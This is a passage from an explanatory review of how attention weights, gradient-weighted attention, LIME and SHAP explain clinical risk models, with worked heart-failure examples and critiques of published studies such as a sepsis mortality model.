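The researchers trained each version ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the people each time, and compared the average attention weights. In the two versions without uncertainty modelling, the correlations between runs averaged 0.01 and 0.1. Any two runs shared most of their data and predicted diabetes well, but a variable that had a high weight in one was little or no more likely than any other to have a high weight in the other.

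With uncertainty modelling the correlations rose to 0.99 and 0.66, but the researchers attribute this consistency to the weights being close to equal. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 if one variable has all the weight and about 0.008 if 127 variables share it equally. Both versions with uncertainty modelling scored 0.01. In both, the amount of walking had a weight of 0.050, about six times an equal share, and this one outlier may account for much of the correlation.

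Fasting glucose was not among the six variables with the largest average weights in any version. The top-six lists included walking, flu vaccination, home ownership and receipt of a welfare allowance. None of the weights were significantly related to conventional effect sizes, which measure how much people with and without diabetes differ on one variable at a time.

This part of the study is weaker because the researchers scaled observed values to between 0 and 1 but coded missing ones as 99,999. If attention is spread equally across the variables, a missing value contributes about 800 to the sum, while an observed value contributes at most 0.008. A network trained on such data is likely to learn to give little attention to variables that are often missing, however informative they are.

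The conventional effect sizes are also a poor standard of comparison. Two of the six largest are for statistical weights, which correct for the survey's sampling and have nothing to do with health. The effect size for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, has the opposite sign from the one for fasting glucose, though both measures are higher in diabetes. The code for missing values might explain this too, if healthy people were more likely to lack an HbA1c result. Even a sound effect size describes a variable on its own, whereas glucose may add little to a network that already uses HbA1c. Deleting glucose and rerunning the network would better test whether the network used it.

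The disagreement between runs is the more convincing result because it doesn't depend on this benchmark. It means that if a researcher trains one network and reads its weights as a list of risk factors for diabetes, the list will be mostly due to chance. It doesn't prove that the weights misrepresented what the networks used, because each of the ten may really have relied on different variables.

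### The case for the trained weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to swapping attention weights after training, because the network learns them together with its other parameters and each depends on the other. It is easy to find new weights that give the same output for one patient when hundreds of words feed into that output, but this is not the same as finding a different model that makes the same predictions. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

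They proposed stricter tests. Two of their datasets came from MIMIC-III discharge summaries, one for detecting diabetes and the other for telling chronic from acute anaemia. They scored the networks by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

They first checked whether the networks needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia. It made almost no difference for sorting news articles, so they dropped those datasets, reasoning that attention weights can't explain much if the network doesn't need them.

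Next they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simple network that reads each word separately. On diabetes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's weights must therefore contain some information about which words matter, since they helped even a network with no access to the LSTM's hidden states.

Finally, they trained complete networks to imitate the original network's predictions while attending to different words. For diabetes, one such network matched the original F1 of 0.775 with very different attention weights, at an average distance of 0.41 from the original's on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. This is stronger evidence against attention as an explanation than the pasted-in weights, because a single working model produces the alternative weights for every patient.

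Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such alternative weights are less useful. The simple network's F1 on diabetes was only 0.503 when they gave it weights from an imitating network. But these weights came from a more extreme imitator, whose own F1 had fallen to 0.690. In the anaemia task, the corresponding imitator kept its accuracy, and the simple network did as well with the imitator's weights as with the original's (0.932 and 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to the data, where a few telltale words make it hard for an imitator to differ much from the original.

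The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the low correlations with gradients convincing, and they warn researchers against treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction, but they also showed that trained weights are not arbitrary. The imitating networks are still a problem for doctors, because two hospitals could have models that give a patient the same risk but highlight different parts of the notes, and a doctor looking at one display couldn't tell that the other was possible.

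### Combining attention with gradients

Unlike raw attention weights, gradient-weighted attention is specific to a particular output. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) describes a version that works on any transformer. Here is how it works for a risk model that reads diagnoses.

1. Run the patient's record through the model and save the table of attention weights, A, from every head in every layer.
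2. Choose one output, such as the risk of heart failure, and compute its gradient with respect to each weight, written ∇A.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads. This gives one table per layer, Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺.
4. Start with a table R that has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, meaning that each position contains only its own diagnosis. Go through the layers in order, replacing R with R + ĀR each time.
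5. Read the row of R for the position from which the model makes its prediction. Many transformers add an extra position to the record for this purpose.

The third step can reverse a ranking. Suppose one head gives atrial fibrillation a weight of 0.6 and a rash 0.3, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.7. The rash has the higher average attention, 0.5 against 0.4. Suppose also that the gradients in the two heads are 0.5 and −1.0 for fibrillation, and 0.1 and 0 for the rash. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.30 and −0.20 for fibrillation, and 0.03 and 0 for the rash. After the negative product is set to zero and the heads are averaged, fibrillation scores 0.15 and the rash 0.015.

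The fourth step accounts for information that has moved between positions. Suppose the rash's position took in information about fibrillation in the first layer with a score of 0.5, and the prediction position drew on the rash's position in the second layer with a score of 0.2. Multiplying the tables gives fibrillation a score of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for this indirect route, whereas the second layer's weights alone would have credited the rash.

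An earlier version of the method, which also traces relevance back through the rest of the network, did well on photographs. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) tested it by blanking out pixels from most to least relevant and tracking how often the model still recognised the picture. A smaller area under this accuracy curve means that the ranking found the important pixels sooner. The area was 17.0% for the earlier version, 24.0% for raw attention and 20.1% for rollout, which multiplies attention tables across layers without using gradients. On hospital records, Fan and colleagues ranked gradient-weighted attention first. It beat integrated gradients in only four of six comparisons but ran about 15 times faster.

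Because the method discards negative products, it can show what raised a predicted risk but not what lowered it. A doctor who wants to know why a patient's predicted risk is surprisingly low would need a signed attribution method, such as integrated gradients.

### Erasing attention, and erasing data

Joshi and Hauskrecht tested the attention weights in CVTA, their forecaster of clinical measurements, on a public set of intensive-care records. For each forecast, they set the three largest weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. The mean squared error, which had been about 0.0023, rose by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), almost a twentyfold increase. Erasing the three smallest weights lowered the error by only about 0.00001.

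The effect varied a lot between measurements. The error rose more than a hundredfold for oxygen saturation but by about a fifth for troponin I, a marker of heart damage.

These results are much better than those for clinical notes. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) introduced the kind of test that Joshi and Hauskrecht used. In that paper, erasing the largest attention weight in a text classifier left its decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a change that would alter a numerical forecast can leave a yes-or-no decision the same.

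The CVTA test also calls for caution. A weight close to zero contributes almost nothing to a weighted sum, so erasing the smallest weights could hardly have had much effect. Erasing three weights at random would have been a more informative comparison with erasing the three largest. Rescaling also changes the weights on the measurements that remain. In one forecast of lactate for a critically ill patient, the three largest weights were on bicarbonate, lactate and breathing rate, and they added up to 0.50. Erasing them would double every other weight, which could account for some of the added error. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to altering weights after training applies here too, even though the result favours attention. CVTA also forecasts the next measurement, so the test provides little evidence about weights in a model of disease risk.

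Erasing data instead of weights avoids some of these problems, because the network then computes new weights for the altered record. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, did this for models that predict death in hospital, readmission and long stays from 48 hours of intensive-care data. They replaced the measurements that each method ranked highest with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable. The score summarises how much the prediction changed, so higher is better:

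| Model | Raw attention | Integrated gradients | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that sorts values into ranges | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| The same transformer with pretraining | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE, a transformer hybrid | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| STraTS, a transformer that reads exact values | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.007 |

Raw attention beat a random ranking in all four models, so it always carried some information about what the model used. But it was about as good as integrated gradients in only two of them and far worse in the other two. The first two rows are the most worrying because they show the same design with and without pretraining, and pretraining cut attention's score by almost two-thirds. A developer can't assume that attention weights are informative in one model because they were informative in a similar one.

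### Where attention is still useful

On this evidence, a hospital shouldn't present raw attention weights as the reasons for a patient's predicted risk unless someone has tested them in that model. Attention is still useful as a component. It made the LSTMs for clinical notes much more accurate, and its weights are one of the two inputs to gradient-weighted attention. Weights on named measurements, as in CVTA, also seem a reasonable guide to what a short-term forecast depends on.

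Attention is safer to rely on when it points to something a person can check. For example, hospitals assign standard diagnosis codes to each stay, and software can suggest the codes from the discharge summary. A human coder then needs to find the passage that supports each code. If attention highlights a passage, the coder can read it and decide whether it justifies the code, so it matters less whether the highlight fully explains the model's reasoning.

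Raw attention weights show the evidence for a medical code only roughly. In examples from *MDACE* (2023), a set of hospital records in which people marked the evidence for each code, attention highlighted "Atrial" where the annotators had marked "Atrial fibrillation". Training the attention on human annotations produced the full phrase. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) instead multiplies the attention weights by gradient-based scores, a combination that had done best on both faithfulness and plausibility in earlier work. Mistakes are also easier to catch in medical coding. For an aortic valve disorder, the annotators had marked "aortic stenosis" but the raw attention weights highlighted only "Sj", which a coder could see was not enough to support the diagnosis.

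## How do LIME and SHAP explain any model from its inputs and outputs?

Unlike attention weights, LIME and SHAP can explain any risk model, because they only need to rerun it on altered versions of a patient's record. They differ mainly in how much weight they give each rerun.

### LIME fits a simple model around one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME with the example of a model that diagnoses a patient with flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this short list with what doctors already know about flu. LIME produces it in four steps:

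1. Make altered copies of the patient's record, each of which keeps some findings and changes others at random.
2. Run each copy through the risk model and save the predicted risk.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the patient.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the saved risks from a few of the findings, with the heavily weighted copies counting most.

The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. LIME fits the linear model to the risk model's predictions, so it needs no data on patients' actual outcomes.

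Formally, LIME looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]² + Ω(*g*).

Here *f* is the risk model and *z* is an altered copy. The list *z*′ has a 1 for each finding the copy shares with the patient and a 0 for each finding that was changed. The weight π(*z*) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the patient, and σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks as D grows. If D² is the number of changed findings and σ² is 2, copies with one, two and three changes have weights of 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22.

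The term Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any linear model with more than K inputs, so an explanation can use at most K. Finding the best K inputs exactly would take too long, so they choose them with the lasso, a kind of regression that drops weak inputs, and then refit the coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a model of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

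The invented heart-failure model is small enough to do this by hand. It has only eight types of patient, so there is no need to draw copies at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, give all eight types the same weight. Each coefficient is then the average risk of the four types with a finding minus the average risk of the four without it. For age over 75, that is

(6 + 9 + 20 + 26)/4 − (2 + 4 + 8 + 11)/4 = 15.25 − 6.25 = 9.

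The same calculation gives 11 for atrial fibrillation and 3.5 for high blood pressure. The starting value has to make the average prediction equal the average risk of 10.75%, so it is 10.75 − (9 + 11 + 3.5)/2 = −1. In percentage points, the linear model is

risk = −1 + 9 (age) + 11 (fibrillation) + 3.5 (blood pressure).

For the patient with all three findings, the linear model predicts 22.5%, while the risk model predicts 26%. For a patient with no findings, it predicts −1%, which is impossible. A linear model cannot represent interactions, so its predictions are too low at both ends of the table and mostly too high in between. Even so, it accounts for about 90% of the variation in the eight risks. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of fit like this one, so that a doctor can see when the linear model fits badly.

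With a limit of two findings, LIME would drop blood pressure. The starting value would rise to 0.75 and the prediction for the patient would fall to 20.75%. The explanation would be shorter but less accurate.

Equal weights also give all eight types of patient the same equation. Its 9 points for age are the global average, but age adds 15 points for this patient. Weighting by closeness makes LIME local, so the coefficients depend on how large a neighbourhood σ defines.

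Most clinical data are measurements rather than yes-or-no findings, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard LIME software handles them. The software divides each measurement into four ranges at the quartiles of the training data, so each range contains about a quarter of the patients. To create a copy of a patient's data, it picks a range at random for each measurement and draws a value from it. The linear model receives only a 1 or a 0 for each measurement, with 1 meaning that the copy's value is in the same range as the patient's.

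LIME's output for such data therefore consists of ranges, such as "lactate between 1.9 and 2.8", with a coefficient for each. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, apart from sampling noise, the explanation depends only on which ranges the patient's values fall into. Two patients in the same ranges get the same coefficients even if the model gives them different risks. But if a patient's lactate rises from 2.7 to 2.9, it crosses a boundary, and the explanation can change completely.

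More reassuringly, they also found that if the risk model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own. An input that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from noise.

### Shapley values divide the risk exactly

LIME's equation leaves 3.5 points of the invented patient's risk unexplained, whereas SHAP values always add up to the full difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline. SHAP values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley studied how to divide what a group of players earns together. He described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967). Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied this idea to prediction models in 2010, with inputs as the players and the prediction as the earnings. Lundberg and Lee developed it into SHAP in *A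 Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

Take a patient with no findings as the baseline. The risk is 2% for the baseline and 26% for the patient, so there are 24 points to divide. Suppose we start from the baseline and add the patient's findings one at a time. Age adds 4 points if it comes first, because the risk rises from 2% to 6%. It adds 15 if it comes last, because the risk rises from 11% to 26%. Neither order is more correct than the other, so Shapley's solution is to average over all of them:

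| Order of adding the findings | Age | Fibrillation | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| age, fibrillation, blood pressure | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| age, blood pressure, fibrillation | 4 | 17 | 3 |
| fibrillation, age, blood pressure | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| fibrillation, blood pressure, age | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| blood pressure, age, fibrillation | 5 | 17 | 2 |
| blood pressure, fibrillation, age | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| **Average** | **9.17** | **11.17** | **3.67** |

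Every row adds up to 24, so the averages do too. The general formula gives the same averages without listing every order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [*v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of findings that does not include finding *i*. M is the number of findings, |S| is the number in the set, and *v*(S) is the predicted risk when only the findings in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the findings in S come before *i*. For age, S can be empty, fibrillation alone, blood pressure alone, or both:

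φ(age) = ⅓(6 − 2) + ⅙(20 − 8) + ⅙(9 − 4) + ⅓(26 − 11) = 55/6 = 9.17.

The argument for this formula is that only it meets a few reasonable conditions. In the version in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, the shares must add up to the total, and players who never affect the total must get nothing. Interchangeable players must get equal shares. If two games are added together, each player's share must be the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

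Lundberg and Lee's version includes a condition called consistency. If a model changes so that a finding's effect grows or stays the same, whatever the other findings are, that finding's attribution must not fall. An older method for explaining decision trees violates this condition. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a tree that predicts 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The older method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each finding with the change in the average prediction at its split. If the tree splits on fever first, the method credits fever with 20 and cough with 40 for a patient with both symptoms.

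If the model now adds 10 for anyone with a cough, and the new tree splits on cough first, cough's credit falls from 40 to 25 even though cough matters more than before. Its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35, while that of fever stays at 30. Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people online, and the most common answer was to split the credit equally, as SHAP does. This is at best mild support for SHAP, since real risk models are rarely so symmetrical.

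The formula leaves open what it means for an input to be absent. Most risk models cannot run with a blank in place of the patient's age, so someone has to choose what to put there. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common choices:

- A single reference uses a fixed value, as the example does by setting absent findings to "no".
- The marginal approach fills in values from other patients and averages the resulting risks.
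- The conditional approach averages only over patients who share the known findings, so an unknown age would be typical of people with fibrillation if the patient has it.

The marginal and conditional approaches give the same SHAP values when the inputs are independent of one another, but generally different ones otherwise. Both normally use the average risk as the baseline. The invented patient's values would then add up to 15.25 points instead of 24, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret a SHAP value.

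Even with a clear baseline, one number per finding mixes the finding's own effect with its share of interactions. Lundberg and colleagues separate the two with SHAP interaction values, which measure how much more risk two findings add together than separately. For age and fibrillation, the extra risk is 20 − 6 − 8 + 2 = 8 points in patients without high blood pressure and 26 − 9 − 11 + 4 = 10 points in patients with it, an average of 9. The other two pairs average 2 points each. Interactions therefore account for 13 of the 24 points of added risk, and the findings' own effects for the other 11. A doctor who saw only the SHAP values of 9.17, 11.17 and 3.67 could not tell that more than half the added risk comes from combinations.

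### How KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP avoid the full sum

Three findings make eight possible sets, and each extra input doubles the number. A model with 30 inputs has over a billion sets, so computing the sum directly soon becomes impractical. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) note in *Explainable AI for Trees* that exact computation is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm is fast for every model.

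KernelSHAP estimates the values with a regression like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's linear model reproduces the Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and each set of present findings has the weight

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, *s*) × *s* × (M − *s*)],

where *s* is the number of findings present and C(M, *s*) is the number of sets of that size. With three findings, the weight is ⅓ for every set of one or two. For the empty set and the full set, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the linear model has to match the baseline and the patient exactly.

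In the example, SHAP differs from the equally weighted LIME fit only in forcing the line through 2% and 26%. LIME's coefficients of 9, 11 and 3.5 add up to 23.5, half a point short of the 24-point difference between those two values. SHAP divides the missing half point equally among the findings, so the coefficients become 9.17, 11.17 and 3.67.

KernelSHAP saves time by running the model on only a sample of the sets. It can concentrate on sets that are nearly empty or nearly full, because these have the largest weights. With 30 inputs, a set containing one input has a weight of 1/30, while a set containing 15 has a weight of less than a billionth. Even together, the 155 million sets of 15 have only about 13% of the combined weight of the 30 single-input sets. KernelSHAP also estimates all the values in a single regression, so every run of the model contributes to the estimate for every input.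 Lundberg and Lee found that this took fewer runs than estimating each Shapley value separately. The estimates can vary slightly from one sample to the next.

TreeSHAP gives exact results for a given definition of "absent", but works only for decision trees and ensembles of them. For a single set S, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree. At a split on an input in S, it follows the branch that matches the patient. At a split on an absent input, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who went that way. The weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches is *v*(S).

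Repeating this for every set would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once, tracking the proportion of sets of each size that would reach each branch. It needs the sizes because the fraction in Shapley's formula depends on them. The values for an ensemble are the sums of the values for its trees.

For M inputs and T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, this reduces the number of steps from the order of TL2ᴹ to the order of TLD². With 100 inputs and a depth of 10, 2ᴹ is about 10³⁰, while D² is 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained one prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

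Speed matters most when researchers explain a whole dataset. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes a model that uses 333 inputs to predict kidney failure within four years, with data from 10,745 visits. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that explaining every visit with a model-agnostic method would have taken almost two days of computing time, or over three years if it also computed interaction values.

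### From one patient to a ranking of risk factors

A waterfall plot shows the SHAP values for one patient. The baseline is at the bottom, and each row above it has a red bar that moves the prediction right or a blue bar that moves it left. For the invented patient, the plot starts at 2%. Blood pressure moves the prediction to 5.67%, age to 14.83% and fibrillation to 26%. If there are many inputs, the software combines the smallest effects into one row.

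The units are easy to get wrong. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, the default scale is log-odds, according to SHAP's *waterfall plot* documentation. On that scale, the invented patient's plot would run from −3.89 to −1.05, with bars of 0.48 for blood pressure, 1.05 for age and 1.31 for fibrillation. A bar of 1.05 means that age multiplies the odds by about 2.9, not that it adds 1.05 percentage points or multiplies the risk by 2.9.

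Researchers usually rank inputs over a whole population by averaging each input's absolute SHAP values across all patients. In the example, with a patient without findings as the baseline, the SHAP value for age is 0 for the four patient types aged 75 or under. For the four older types, it is 4 points with no other finding, 4.5 with high blood pressure, 8 with fibrillation and 9.17 with both. The average over all eight types is 3.2 points. Fibrillation averages 4.2 points and blood pressure 1.3, so the global ranking is fibrillation, age, blood pressure.

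Absolute values are necessary because positive and negative SHAP values would otherwise cancel out. They also remove the direction of the effect, which is hard to summarise for an entire population. For example, a high cognitive test score would normally lower the predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease and a low one would raise it, so cognitive test scores as a whole cannot have one direction. *Interpreting artificial intelligence models* (Vimbi, Shaffi and Mahmud, 2024), a review of 23 studies that used LIME or SHAP to explain models of the disease, nevertheless describes a hypothetical model in which these scores have the most negative SHAP value across the dataset, and presents this as a strong association with a lower probability of the disease.

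A summary plot, or beeswarm plot, keeps this information. It has a row for each input, with one dot per patient. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the patient's measurement was low (blue) or high (red). In the example, the age row would have four blue dots at zero and red dots at 4, 4.5, 8 and 9.17. The red dots are spread out even though all four patients are over 75, because the effect of age depends on the other findings.

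Lundberg and colleagues made such a plot for a model that predicted deaths among 14,407 Americans over about 20 years. For many medical tests, the plot had a long tail to the right, which means that unusual results greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. There were no similar tails to the left, where results lower the risk. As they put it, there are many ways to die abnormally early but not many ways to live abnormally long. In their earlier version of this analysis, systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) had a large effect on predicted risk for only a minority of people, and the effect of a high reading was greater in younger people.

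A bar chart of average absolute SHAP values can hide the difference between a small effect in everyone and a large effect in a few people, because both can have the same average. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* documentation suggests sorting inputs by their largest absolute value instead to find rare, strong effects. An input near the bottom of a global ranking may therefore still be important for a particular patient.

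SHAP can also divide up a model's error instead of its prediction, which helps developers look for faults. Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap did not show up in the model's overall error, but the part of the error assigned to one of the rooms changed abruptly. They also used the method to find a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's records that affected the data on general anaesthesia.

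LIME's explanations don't combine across patients as naturally as SHAP's, because each one is fitted separately. Ribeiro and colleagues instead choose a small set of patients whose explanations together cover the most important inputs, and have people read those explanations.

### Both methods on one model of sepsis

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied LIME and SHAP to the same model in *Interpretive machine learning predicts short-term mortality risk in elderly sepsis patients*. Sepsis is a life-threatening, organ-damaging reaction to infection. The researchers used the records of 4,056 intensive-care patients aged 65 or over at a Boston hospital, 1,259 (31%) of whom died within 28 days.

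The researchers started with 49 variables and repeatedly removed the least useful until eight remained. The main ones, in order of importance, were bicarbonate, the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS), lactate, platelets, the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air the patient breathes (PaO₂/FiO₂), systolic blood pressure and sodium. They trained six kinds of model on 2,865 patients and tested them on the other 1,191. XGBoost did best, with an AUC of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.90), compared with 0.82 (0.79 to 0.84) for logistic regression. At the threshold they used, XGBoost correctly identified 64% of the patients who died and 93% of those who survived.

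The SHAP baseline was 0.311, which matches the share of patients who died, so the values appear to be in probabilities, not log-odds. Zhu and colleagues single out GCS in the summary plot as having a significant impact, with higher values raising the predicted risk. Higher platelets, PaO₂/FiO₂, blood pressure and sodium lowered it. They also plotted two individual patients. For one who died, high lactate and low PaO₂/FiO₂, platelets and bicarbonate raised the predicted risk. The other patient, who survived, also had a low PaO₂/FiO₂, but high bicarbonate, high platelets and a low GCS outweighed its effect.

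The GCS result looks backwards on the standard scale, which runs from 3 for a deep coma to 15 for a fully alert patient. The median in this dataset is 1, which is below the standard minimum, so the researchers must have used a recoded version in which higher is worse. SHAP explained the variable correctly as the model received it, but a doctor who didn't know about the recoding could draw the opposite conclusion from the plot.

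LIME gave its results as ranges. For a patient who survived, bicarbonate between 28 and 32, lactate between 1.9 and 2.8 and systolic pressure between 150 and 167 all supported survival. The figure of 0.89 for this case seems to be the model's predicted probability that the patient would survive, which doesn't measure the model's accuracy, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as high prediction accuracy.

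They then combined LIME's explanations for 2,500 patients and identified ranges that they associate with a higher risk of death. Comparing these with the quartiles of the training data shows where the cut-offs came from:

| Variable | Range linked to higher risk | Quartiles in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Bicarbonate (mEq/L) | 25 or lower | 25, 28, 32 |
| GCS, as recoded | above 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
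| Lactate (mmol/L) | above 4.8 | 1.9, 2.8, 4.8 |
| PaO₂/FiO₂ | below 283 | 283, 341, 419 |

Every cut-off is a quartile that LIME's software set before it ran the model on any altered record, so the cut-offs are not levels at which the model's predicted risk suddenly rises. In a hospital with less severely ill patients, the same software would have produced different cut-offs. A bicarbonate of 25 is well within the normal range, so it would make a poor alarm threshold.

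Zhu and colleagues suggest that such ranges may suit clinical decisions better and be easier to understand, but that ease makes a doctor more likely to mistake a quartile for a clinical threshold. Developers can give LIME medically meaningful boundaries instead. They can also plot each patient's SHAP value against the measurement, which shows where the predicted risk starts to rise. In Lundberg and colleagues' kidney model, such a plot showed the risk increasing from a systolic pressure of about 125.

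Some of the study's conclusions also go beyond what either method can support. Zhu and colleagues write that doctors must intervene rapidly when PaO₂/FiO₂ falls, to prevent death. This may be good medical advice, but it is a causal claim, and the explanations describe only associations. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that their tools have increased healthcare providers' confidence in the predictions, but they report no test in which clinicians used the tools.

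## How far can LIME and SHAP be trusted?

LIME coefficients and SHAP values depend on the explainer's settings as well as on the risk model and the patient. The invented heart-failure model is small enough to show how much the settings matter.

The LIME fit in the previous section gave all eight types of patient equal weight. Suppose LIME instead uses only the patient with all three findings and the three types that lack one of them. Each coefficient is then the number of points by which the risk falls when one finding is missing: 15 for age, 17 for fibrillation and 6 for blood pressure. Suppose also that SHAP compares the patient with the average risk of 10.75% instead of with a patient who has no findings. The model and the patient are the same in every row:

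| Method and setting | Age | Fibrillation | Blood pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, all eight types | 9 | 11 | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| LIME, the patient and the three closest types | 15 | 17 | 6 | 38 |
| SHAP, compared with no findings | 9.17 | 11.17 | 3.67 | 24 |
| SHAP, compared with the average | 5.96 | 6.96 | 2.33 | 15.25 |

Every row is correct, but each measures something different. The narrow LIME fit shows how the predicted risk changes when one finding changes and the others stay the same, which is probably what a doctor means by asking how much age matters for this patient. But its coefficients add up to more than the patient's whole risk, and it would predict a risk of −12% for someone with no findings.

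The order of the findings is the same in all four rows, but changing a setting can also change what is being explained. A patient with only high blood pressure has a risk of 4%. Compared with no findings, this risk is slightly raised, and SHAP explains the increase by giving blood pressure 2 points and the other two inputs nothing. Compared with the average, the risk is low, and SHAP explains this by giving blood pressure 1.3 points, being 75 or under −3.5 and not having fibrillation −4.5.

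Medical researchers rarely report settings like these, though Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for doing so. Caterson and colleagues reviewed 76 studies, published between 2017 and mid-2023, that applied model-agnostic explainers to health records. Of these, 63 used SHAP. Only one of the studies that used SHAP or LIME reported the settings it used.

### Random sampling

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can give different explanations. *S-LIME* (2021) shows this with a 500-tree model trained on breast cancer data. The researchers ran LIME repeatedly on one case, using 1,000 new copies each time and limiting explanations to five inputs. The selected inputs varied between runs, and even the top three came in different orders.

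In the invented model, LIME's ranking of age and fibrillation becomes more stable with more copies. If LIME draws copies at random from the eight types and weights them equally, the coefficients settle at 9 for age and 11 for fibrillation once there are enough copies. With only 25 copies, LIME would rank age above fibrillation in roughly one run in fifteen, and with 100 copies, in about one in a thousand. The coefficients vary because a straight-line formula fits the model imperfectly, so they depend on which types happen to come up most often. If the three effects just added together, almost any sample would give the same coefficients.

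A developer can set a random seed so that the software draws the same copies every time. This makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate, and it hides the noise from the reader. Drawing more copies reduces the noise, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. It seems better to run LIME several times and report how much the results vary, which is the idea behind *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020).

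Using more copies does not remove the effect of an arbitrary setting. *GLIME* (2023) varied the reference, the values that replace the removed parts of an input. It compared the resulting lists of top features using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features the lists share by the number that appear in either. The average index stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 copies. For comparison, two top-five lists that share four features score 0.67.

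TreeSHAP avoids this random variation, but KernelSHAP does not.

### Correlated measurements and impossible patients

Haemoglobin and haematocrit are two blood measurements that usually fall together in anaemia. Suppose both are low in half of all patients and normal in the other half. A model uses only haemoglobin and predicts a risk of 20% if it is low and 10% if it is normal. The predicted risk for a patient with low values is therefore 5 percentage points above the average of 15%.

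Marginal SHAP, which fills in absent values from any patient, gives all 5 points to haemoglobin and none to haematocrit, because changing haematocrit never changes the prediction. Conditional SHAP fills in absent values only from patients who match the known values. A low haematocrit implies a low haemoglobin, so knowing either one raises the expected prediction to 20%. Each measurement therefore gets 2.5 points, even though the model ignores haematocrit.

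Such results are a good reason to prefer marginal SHAP for finding out which inputs a model uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that marginal SHAP drops inputs in the right way, and that attempts to improve SHAP with conditional values are flawed.

Marginal SHAP runs the model on impossible patients, such as one with low haemoglobin and a normal haematocrit. Caterson and colleagues give the example of a person 2 metres tall who weighs 40 kg. A model has no training data on such people, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary.

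This can change the explanation completely. Suppose a second model makes the same predictions for every real patient, but would predict 60% for low haemoglobin with normal haematocrit and 10% for normal haemoglobin with low haematocrit. Marginal SHAP now gives haemoglobin 15 points and haematocrit −10. The conditional values are still 2.5 each, because they depend only on combinations that occur. Developers can also exploit explainers' reliance on unrealistic inputs to hide what a model uses.

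*DynSHAP* (2026) describes marginal SHAP as answering what the model would predict if someone changed an input directly, and conditional SHAP as answering what it would predict for a realistic case with that input value. A developer checking whether a model uses a patient's postcode needs the marginal version. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) points out that researchers who want to know which measurements carry information about risk need the conditional version. The conditional version requires estimating how all the inputs vary together, which is difficult with many inputs and few patients. Recent releases of the standard TreeSHAP software use marginal values by default.

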